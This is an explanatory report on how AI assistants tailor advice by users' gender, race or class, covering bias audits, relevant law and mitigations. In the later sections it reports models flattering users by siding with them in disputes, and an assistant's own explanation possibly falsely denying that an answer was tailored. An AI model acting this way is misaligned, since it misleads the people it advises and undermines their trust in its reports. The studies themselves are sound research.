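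Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o, which scored at least 0.95 on popular older tests, rarely exceeded 0.75 on either measure. Telling models to be unbiased nearly always lowered their difference awareness. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither women nor men were. Telling models to notice differences led them to also distinguish between groups where they shouldn't.

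Newer models may understand more than such scores suggest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, to decide whether group membership should matter before answering. This method gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test, even against a method that showed the model solved examples from the same test. But giving a model the correct decision about whether group membership should matter did not always improve its final answer.

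Those four tests depend on value judgments that people dispute, such as whether anyone should try to raise the number of Black university teachers. Wang and colleagues also left medical differences out of their questions. The questions concern groups in general, so a model could answer them all correctly and still misjudge the person it is advising.

Advice about leave is relevant to the woman with the job offer if she expects to have a child, but her gender is weak evidence that she does. A man who expects a child needs to know about leave too. The student's poverty matters if she would have to pay the fees herself. The $1,500 matters most directly, because anyone with so little saved needs to be able to withdraw it quickly. Here the assistant is responding to the user's own finances, so it should give the same answer to a rich heir who is temporarily short of cash and can't get money from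 family.

Likely discrimination is harder to handle. If employers react worse to women who ask for more pay, as recruiters did in an experiment by Chotiputsilp and colleagues, an assistant should tell a woman negotiating her pay about the risk and let her choose the figure. It should not ignore the risk or lower her target without telling her.

### People whom the standard answer does not suit

Because preference training favours the majority's taste, some researchers argue that personalisation is fairer to minorities than a single standard answer. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, points out that favouring the majority leaves out more people when preferences differ in several ways. If 60% of people held the majority preference on each of three unrelated matters, such as directness, length and formality, only about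 22% (0.6³) would be in the majority on all three. Gârbacea adds that many raters are English-speaking, Western and educated, so answers that seem neutral often follow their norms. For example, models describe a Western wedding when asked what a wedding looks like.

Gârbacea claims that tailoring can help people with unusual preferences without disadvantaging the majority. As evidence, Gârbacea cites an improvement of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a set of tests that includes tasks such as writing a headline in a particular author's style. These tasks are quite different from giving advice on money or study. The argument is also about individual preferences, which a user can state or show over time, so it supports giving a beginner a simpler explanation of stock funds but not assuming that a woman is a beginner.

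### Using group facts only with permission

Another view, held by Kantharuban and colleagues, is that an assistant should ideally use a person's identity only when the person wants it to, and otherwise make neutral assumptions. It should also be open about any use of identity. A student who asks for university recommendations and adds "keep in mind, I am Black" is inviting tailored suggestions, whereas one who mentions volunteering for a community organisation is not.

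On this view, the assistant should not have used the woman's gender to suggest parental leave, because she hadn't invited it to. The student's case depends on what she meant by mentioning money. If she wanted affordable courses, the assistant may filter by cost, but it may not treat her background as evidence of weaker grades. The saver who writes "I have $1,500, how should I invest it?" clearly wants the assistant to use that figure in its advice. If the assistant instead inferred the figure from last month's conversation about late rent, it should say so, so the user can correct it.

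Permission to tailor advice does not guarantee that the advice will be good. When users stated their race, the chatbots that Kantharuban and colleagues tested emphasized science and technology programmes to Asian students and agricultural ones to Black students. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B suggested to Black users were home to only 7.8% of the Black residents of the three cities studied. Users who are not white can also get worse advice if they don't state their race, because the chatbots' default answers suited white users and others had to reveal more about themselves to get equally good ones.

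### How an accurate average can keep itself true

Even if most poor students choose cheaper universities, that isn't enough reason to recommend those universities to them, because students who follow the advice will be counted in the next set of statistics.

In an invented example, only 10% of poor students apply to selective universities, because of the cost. A new grant removes that obstacle, and 40% would now apply if they decided for themselves. But 80% of them follow an assistant's advice, and each year the developer retrains the assistant on the previous year's applications. The share who apply is then:

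share applying = 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × share advised to apply

The result depends on how the assistant uses the statistics. It might recommend selective universities to the same proportion of students as applied to them the year before. Or it might recommend the most common choice to everyone, as models did when they invented workers who were all the same gender.

| | Advice in proportion to last year's choices | Advice always the most common choice |
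|---|---|---|
| Before the grant | 10% | 10% |
| Year 1 | 16% | 8% |
| Year 2 | 21% | 8% |
| Year 5 | 30% | 8% |
| Year 10 | 37% | 8% |

If the assistant recommends options in proportion to how often people chose them, the old average fades slowly. If it always recommends the most common choice, the grant never has any visible effect. The assistant's expectation that poor students choose less selective universities is then right 92% of the time, so an evaluation of its accuracy would show no problem.

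Real students also listen to teachers and parents, and no study has yet shown AI advice creating such a loop. The mechanism is familiar from policing and hiring, though. Kusner and colleagues describe neighbourhoods where more police make more arrests, which makes the residents look more criminal to anyone who learns from arrest records. The economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury showed in 1993 that if employers believe a group is less skilled, the belief can become true, because people in that group have less reason to train if they expect no reward.

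### Widening the options

Advice based on group averages will tend to preserve past disadvantage if that disadvantage shaped the averages. A more ambitious view is that assistants should show disadvantaged people a wider range of options than others like them usually take. For guidance, Wang and colleagues point to the philosopher John Rawls's principle that social and economic inequalities should be arranged to benefit the least advantaged most.

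For the student, this would mean adding selective universities with full funding, even though few students like her apply. The woman with the job offer would hear about shares and a higher salary as well as leave. Suggesting more options is riskier for the saver, because someone with $1,500 who buys shares may have to sell them at a loss if the boiler breaks. The assistant could recommend keeping this money safe and explain how stock funds work for when the user has more to invest.

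The charge of paternalism is serious if the assistant pushes the ambitious plan or exaggerates its chances, especially because a failed plan harms a poor person more than a rich one. The charge is much weaker if the assistant only includes the plan among the options and is honest about its odds and costs. An assistant can do that for every user, without guessing who is disadvantaged or whose modest wish is an adaptive preference.

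None of these views justifies suggesting parental leave to women but not to men when neither has mentioned children. All of them except the strictest version of counterfactual fairness allow advice based on the saver's own stated finances. They differ mainly over the student. An answer that includes both affordable courses and funded places at selective universities would be acceptable under most of them, and she would have only a little more to read.

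### American law mainly covers those who decide

US discrimination law mostly applies to people who make decisions or provide something. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employers, unions and employment agencies. An assistant that suggests a lower salary target to a woman is normally none of these, although one that regularly finds jobs for people might count as an employment agency. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lenders, and its discrimination rules also cover businesses that regularly refer people to lenders.

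Housing law comes closest to regulating advice. Courts have long applied the Fair Housing Act to estate agents who steer Black and white buyers towards different neighbourhoods. The chatbots that suggested neighbourhoods with more residents of the user's own race did something similar, but courts have not settled whether the Act covers a general assistant.

Where these laws apply, treating people differently because of their group's average is often illegal, even if the average is accurate. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that Los Angeles's water and power department could not require women to pay more into its pension fund, even though women live longer on average. But none of the three laws prohibits discrimination against people for being poor, apart from a ban on refusing credit because someone's income comes from public assistance. A poor student or saver would usually have to show that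 the treatment also disadvantaged a protected group, such as people of a particular race.

That argument relies on disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral practice can be illegal if it harms one group more and has no adequate justification. The Supreme Court first accepted it in 1971, according to the Justice Department's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026). The doctrine matters for AI because developers rarely intend a model to favour anyone.

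### The federal retreat and the states' responses

In April 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and several have since abandoned it. The change is clearest in credit. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule stating that the credit law does not recognise disparate impact (*12 CFR Part 1002*), and the Justice Department reached the same conclusion in a June opinion. In August the Federal Trade Commission ended its own disparate-impact enforcement, though it still pursues intentional discrimination in credit (Berry 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The FTC objects that "almost any conceivable policy or practice affects different groups differently". That is true, but disparate-impact law has generally allowed businesses to defend practices they can justify.

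The credit rule also narrowed the CFPB's ban on discouraging applicants to statements that show an intent to discriminate. The ban had previously covered statements that merely gave a bad impression, so a bank's chatbot that gently talked women out of applying would now be harder to challenge. The rule also stops lenders from using race or sex to define who qualifies for special credit programmes, which limits one way of widening options. It took effect on 21 July, according to the GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), and the bureau accepted that some consumers may face weaker legal protection or greater barriers to credit. In October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn parts of the rule, according to their lawyers' statement (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

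The federal housing department, HUD (2026), proposed in January to delete its disparate-impact regulations and leave the question to the courts. The Supreme Court had accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. The federal employment regulator has sent the White House a plan to rescind its decades-old guidelines on hiring practices, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. But Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so the regulator can't abolish it and workers can still sue. The Education Department dropped the standard for schools in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

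The states have moved in different directions. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, or from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law and dropped the requirement that companies prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The new law focuses on transparency and consumer rights when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about people. It takes effect in January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)). The new law probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that advises a student on which universities to apply to, because the student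 makes the decision.

### European law

EU equality directives ban direct and indirect discrimination by race and gender at work and in the supply of goods and services. Indirect discrimination, which is close to disparate impact, is a neutral practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage and is not an appropriate and necessary way of achieving a legitimate aim. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exception that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums when reliable statistics supported it. The directives could cover a paid assistant as a service, though they predate chatbots and it is unclear when a skewed recommendation would count as worse treatment. They do not list poverty or class as protected grounds.

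Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities arising from age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A system that pushes payday loans on people who can't pay their rent might be banned, but one that suggests a cheaper degree almost certainly would not be.

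The Act's stricter duties apply to listed high-risk uses, including recruitment, university admissions and credit scoring. These again involve decisions about people, so the list generally doesn't cover a student's own chatbot. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

European data protection law partly supports the view that an AI should have people's permission before it uses their identity to tailor advice. Companies need explicit consent or another specific legal ground to process data on ethnicity, religion or health, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this includes data that reveal such traits indirectly. This stricter requirement does not cover gender or income.

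### When financial advice carries legal duties

Financial professionals must tailor their advice. In the United States, brokers must act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, and investment advisers owe their clients a broader duty of loyalty and care. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an adviser as someone in the business of advising on securities for compensation, and it exempts publishers, such as newspapers, whose advice is general and impersonal. A chatbot that builds a portfolio around a subscriber's salary looks less like a newspaper, but it is unsettled whether the subscription counts as payment for investment advice.

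In the EU, the MiFID II directive applies to personal recommendations about particular financial instruments. "Buy this fund" could therefore count, but "keep 60% of your savings in stocks" probably would not, even though a skewed percentage can cost someone a lot of money over 40 years. Before making a recommendation, a regulated firm must ask about the client's knowledge and experience, finances, ability to bear losses, goals and tolerance for risk, and using an automated system does not reduce this responsibility. If the firm can't get the information, it must not recommend anything. A general chatbot outside these rules can guess the missing answers and recommend a portfolio anyway.

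## What narrows the gaps and what fails to

The law rarely covers the advice a general chatbot gives, so narrowing the gaps depends mostly on what developers build and partly on what users do. They can intervene before the model receives a cue, while it generates its advice, or after it answers.

### Hiding facts about the user

The most obvious remedy is to hide the cue from the model. Priyanshu and colleagues tried this with the shopping agents that recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. The agents could look up five traits in a stored profile, and the researchers blocked one trait at a time. The table shows the resulting gap, in dollars a month, between the prices of the insurance recommended to wealthy and poor users.

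| Trait blocked | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 284 | 217 | 191 | 122 |
| Finances | −9 | −3 | −1 | −14 |
| Job | 317 | 246 | 210 | 171 |
| Health | 323 | 219 | 220 | 126 |
| Life events | 287 | 232 | 201 | 124 |
| Neighbourhood | 317 | 236 | 210 | 131 |

Hiding users' finances from the models nearly closed the gap, while hiding anything else left it in place or widened it. The largest increase among these models was 40%, when the user's job was hidden from GPT-5.5. The paper's main text puts this wider gap at $151 and reports the same effect for hiding the neighbourhood, but its detailed results show $171 for the job and only $131 for the neighbourhood.

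Hiding users' jobs widened the gap, probably because the agent then relied more on their finances. Half of the wealthy users had low-paid jobs, so hiding the job removed a fact that contradicted their finances. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect instead that many signals reveal wealth, so hiding one leaves others as proxies. But every wealthy user in their study had a poor counterpart with the same job, health, life events and neighbourhood, so none of those traits could stand in for wealth.

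The same design makes blocking finances look more effective than it would be in practice. Once the agent could not see a user's finances, it had essentially the same information about the wealthy user and the poor counterpart, so any remaining gap could only be due to chance. With real people, an agent that can still see jobs and postcodes could often work out who is wealthy, because these tend to match income. The experiment did not measure how much of the gap would remain in that case.

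Hiding users' finances from agents might not help poor users much. Most of the insurance gap came from agents finding better plans for wealthy users, so hiding finances would narrow the gap mainly by taking that fuller cover away from them.

Anthropic has built a form of blocking into Claude's memory. In August 2026 it announced that Claude would not store subjects such as race, gender identity, health or religion unless the user allowed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). Anthropic also designed Claude not to save anything from chats where it has used the user's linked financial accounts, according to its page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. But by default Claude does remember the user's job and the people and places in their life. The open models that Bouchaud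 and Ramaciotti tested could infer gender and, less accurately, class from a job alone.

### Setting a limit in dollars

Users can restrict an agent's options instead of the information it receives. In the flight experiment, a $200 limit narrowed the gap more than a request for the cheapest flight, though it did not close the gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Part of this improvement is arithmetic. The cheapest flight cost $91, so an agent that obeys a $200 limit cannot produce a gap of more than $109, whereas the full list allowed a gap of almost $800. A limit is also easier for users to check, since they can see that a $336 flight costs more than $200 but not whether it is the cheapest of 200 flights.

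But the user has to know what a reasonable price is, and a limit that is too low can exclude the better choice. The experiment's limit for insurance, $220 a month, would have ruled out the $400 plan that saved the ill person $2,000 a year in the earlier example.

A similar approach might work for pay. Someone could ask what the best-paid quarter of people in a job earn in their city, instead of asking what a good salary for them would be. The answer then depends less on assumptions about the person, though it still depends on good pay data.

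### Asking instead of guessing

By asking clarifying questions, an assistant can rely on facts about the person instead of assumptions about their group. When the woman with the late rent asks how to retrain as an accountant, the assistant could ask how much she can spend and how many hours a week she can study. In the statistical discrimination formula, her answers raise w, the weight on individual information, so the model's assumptions about people who fall behind on rent matter less. The school counselling experiment supports this indirectly, since the class differences shrank when the models had students' grades.

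A question is worth asking if the answer could change the advice and a wrong guess would leave the person much worse off. In the invented figures used earlier, the degree was worth $73,600 more than the certificate on average. Suppose an assistant assumes that nobody like her can manage a degree, and is wrong about three people in ten. The assumption then costs the group an average of about $22,000 per person, which easily justifies spending a minute on questions. Asking the same questions before giving a lasagne recipe would only annoy the user.

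An assistant's questions can carry the same prejudice as its answers. If it asks only users who sound poor whether they can afford a degree, it has already made an assumption about them, and the question may put them off. Asking everyone the same few questions avoids this. Regulated investment firms in Europe already have to ask about a client's circumstances before they recommend anything.

Sharing personal details with an assistant also reduces a user's privacy. If she explains her finances to get better advice on courses, the assistant may store that information and use it months later when she asks about a flight. If she would rather not share it, the assistant can give a conditional answer, recommending the degree if she has $8,000 and four years, and the certificate if she needs a better job by next summer. This answer is a little longer but doesn't require her to disclose anything.

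Even complete information does not remove every difference. Tonneau and colleagues wrote salary requests that stated every legitimate factor in someone's pay, and GPT-5.2's average recommendation still changed with the cue.

Most of the audits provide little evidence on how well asking the user questions would work, because they required the model to answer with a single word or number, or ended after one reply. A model may also fail to detect that it needs to ask. GPT-5, for example, chose between two occupations for a user based on a list of sports in its memory.

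### Telling the model to ignore identity

When Curi and colleagues told Italian pension advisers about their bias against women, the gap disappeared in the next case. Telling a model to ignore who is asking is just as easy but less reliable.

In their study of real conversations, Neplenbroek and colleagues instructed the models not to base advice on any characteristic of the user. The number of significant differences between groups fell from 13 to 1 for political questions but stayed at 10 for questions about benefits and 12 for questions about salaries. One likely reason is that the models were responding mainly to topics such as budget travel, which an instruction about identity does not cover.

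*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tests whether a model can disregard something it has already read. GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, made 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Each decision appeared in eight versions that varied the person's race and gender, and in a ninth that mentioned neither. The ninth version gave the model's truly blind answer, and the table shows how far the model was from that answer, on average, under each instruction. Distances are in logits, where a difference of one logit multiplies the odds of a yes by about 2.7.

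| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The instructions mostly reduced the average differences between groups, although both models still favoured Black people. But every instruction moved individual answers further from the blind ones, and some models overcorrected. In a scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 originally favoured men, but when told to answer as if it did not know the applicant's gender, it favoured women by a larger margin.

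These distances overstate the practical effect, because many of them would not change the decision. For example, when the probability of a yes rises from 99% to 99.9%, the difference is more than two logits, but the decision is still yes.

Consulting a copy of the model that could not see the person's race or gender worked much better. Christian and Mazor removed both from the request, sent it to a fresh copy, and showed the copy's answer to the original model. Both models tested usually adopted that answer, and no significant bias for or against any group remained. Putting the redacted request into the same conversation and telling the model to consider only that version was not enough, and the models' answers still differed from the fresh copies' answers by 3.81 and 7.25 logits.

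The models could also consult a copy without being required to, but they seldom did. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen consulted one 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 24% of the time. GPT-4.1 also left gendered pronouns in about a third of its requests to the copy. The method takes more computing and delays the answer.

Using it for advice would be harder, because someone has to decide which facts to remove. A request for advice on maternity pay makes no sense if the mention of pregnancy is removed. The user's topics and way of writing would also remain unless the assistant rewrote the whole message.

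Christian and Mazor found a similar pattern with flattery. They described 60 disputes, such as one between flatmates over washing up, and asked the models which side was right. GPT-4.1 tended to side with the user, but telling it not to be sycophantic made it side against the user. Letting it consult a copy of itself that had not been told which side the user was on reduced this bias. Some bias remained because GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it did not.

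### Changing the model itself

Developers can also edit the model's activations while it writes. In their earlier study of simulated conversations, Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes to detect the user's group. They then multiplied the probe weights for the target group by a chosen factor and added the result to the activations at several layers.

Editing the models worked well when the user had stated their group. After six rounds of conversation about interests associated with a different group, the edited models still rated the stated group as most likely in more than 77% of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. If the factor was too large, the answers broke down until they contained only the group's name.

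The edit mostly failed for users who had said nothing about themselves, which is the more common situation, since few people state their race or class before asking for advice. When the researchers pushed the activations towards "no information", the models' answers to indirect requests, such as writing a story about the user's culture, mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

Correcting a model's assumptions about a user doesn't make its advice fair. A model that has correctly identified a user as a woman may still suggest a lower salary than it would for a man.

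Training can teach a model when to disregard a profile. Fang and colleagues matched general questions with randomly chosen user profiles and generated several answers to each. The preferred answers were correct, did not use the profile and stated that it was irrelevant, while the rejected answers were wrong. They then trained two very small models on 500 pairs of preferred and rejected answers and repeated their test of emotional understanding.

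| Percent, before → after training | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in favour of advantaged users (points) | 5.5 → −2.3 | 1.7 → 0.4 |
| Emotional understanding | 53.3 → 63.7 | 59.1 → 60.3 |
| General knowledge | 55.7 → 62.4 | 59.6 → 66.4 |
| Following instructions | 59.5 → 55.4 | 60.9 → 58.8 |

The gap shrank in both models, though in Gemma it reversed to favour disadvantaged users. Both models became more accurate but worse at following instructions. Because the preferred answers were also the correct ones, some of the improvement may come simply from training on correct answers. Fang and colleagues did not report how the trained models handled questions where the profile should matter. A model trained to ignore profiles too readily might recommend a walnut cake to someone with a nut allergy.

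A third approach changes the reward model. Zhao and colleagues compared several ways of making it more accurate for people with rare preferences. One learns a separate representation of each user. Another adds a penalty when the scores differ too much between users. Their own method, PAFO, trains specialist models for the common and rare preferences, then trains a single model to reproduce the outputs of whichever specialist suits each user. It requires information about each user's group only during training. The table shows the percentage of people's choices that each reward model predicted correctly in the two collections of comparisons.

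| Method | Rare, first collection | Common, first collection | Rare, second collection | Common, second collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 57 | 88 | 31 | 79 |
| Representation of each user | 70 | 89 | 70 | 78 |
| Fairness penalty | 71 | 90 | 69 | 79 |
| PAFO | 75 | 91 | 74 | 79 |

Most of the improvement came from representing each user, and PAFO added about 5 more points for rare preferences. The combined model matters because a specialist does poorly outside its specialty. In the second collection, the specialist for rare preferences was right 83% of the time on those but only 49% of the time on common ones.

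Better predictions of rare preferences could help a poor student who wants an ambitious plan, but they would not correct for adaptive preferences, which the reward model would learn just as accurately. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether an assistant trained on PAFO's scores gives different advice.

### What users can see and switch off

The main assistants now give users several ways to see and limit what shapes an answer, although not every account has every feature.

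| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it remembers | A summary that users can correct | A list of topics that users can edit or delete | A summary that users can correct |
| What shaped an answer | Sources listed below some answers | Links to past chats it has searched | An explanation, sometimes only on request |
| An answer without memory | An unpersonalised temporary chat | A chat with memory switched off, or an incognito chat | A chat with personalisation off, or a regenerated answer |

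The companies acknowledge gaps in these tools. OpenAI warns in *Memory in ChatGPT* that the sources may not include every factor behind an answer and that the summary may leave out details. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but does not delete it. In both ChatGPT and Claude, deleting a conversation may not delete the memories that came from it, so the woman who deletes her March conversation about late rent could still get advice based on it in September.

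A record of what the software retrieved is a more trustworthy disclosure of tailoring than the model's own explanation, since that explanation can be a false denial that the answer was tailored. According to Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Gemini is meant to identify which connected information it used, and users can ask if it doesn't. Google also aims to keep it from making unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as health.

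ChatGPT might show the woman that it used her March conversation, but not that it assumed she could spend at most $2,000. A note stating that assumption would be more useful because she could correct it. The dashboard that Chen and colleagues designed does this for assumptions about class and education, but the probes behind it may be unreliable.

The most practical check is to compare an answer with one written without memory. This is easiest in Gemini, where users can regenerate the answer without personalisation. Google notes that if they switch personalisation off partway through a chat, Gemini can still use what they said earlier in it. In ChatGPT and Claude, users have to start a new chat with memory off and ask their question again.

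This check can catch a large difference, such as a degree that appears in only one of the answers. It is no use for small ones, because answers vary even when nothing about the user changes. Given how much GPT-5.2's investment advice varies, someone would need about 200 answers with memory and 200 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 1.8 percentage points in the recommended share of stocks.

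An answer generated without memory is not neutral, because it still depends on the wording and subject of the request and on the model's default assumptions about users. Those defaults can suit some groups better than others, as Kantharuban and colleagues found for white users.

Changing account settings cannot tell a user what the assistant would have told someone else. If a woman gets the same salary target with memory on and off, she knows that her memories did not lower it, but not whether a man would have got a higher one.

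### What outside auditors can add

Only a comparison across many users or test profiles can answer that question, which is the main argument for regular audits by people outside the company. Auditors would need to test the assistant with memory and connected accounts turned on, use several cues, and repeat the test when the company changes the model.

Auditors should also test the advice with and without each remedy. A developer who checked only the average gap between groups might have concluded that Christian and Mazor's instructions worked. They also need to report what each group received, because a company could close a gap in insurance advice by recommending worse plans to everyone.

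Privacy can make audits harder. If an assistant does not store its users' race or gender identity, the company has less information to check whether real members of those groups get different advice. Invented test profiles avoid this problem but miss differences in what real users write. To study those differences, a company could ask users to volunteer details about themselves for the audit alone, and keep those details out of the assistant's memory.
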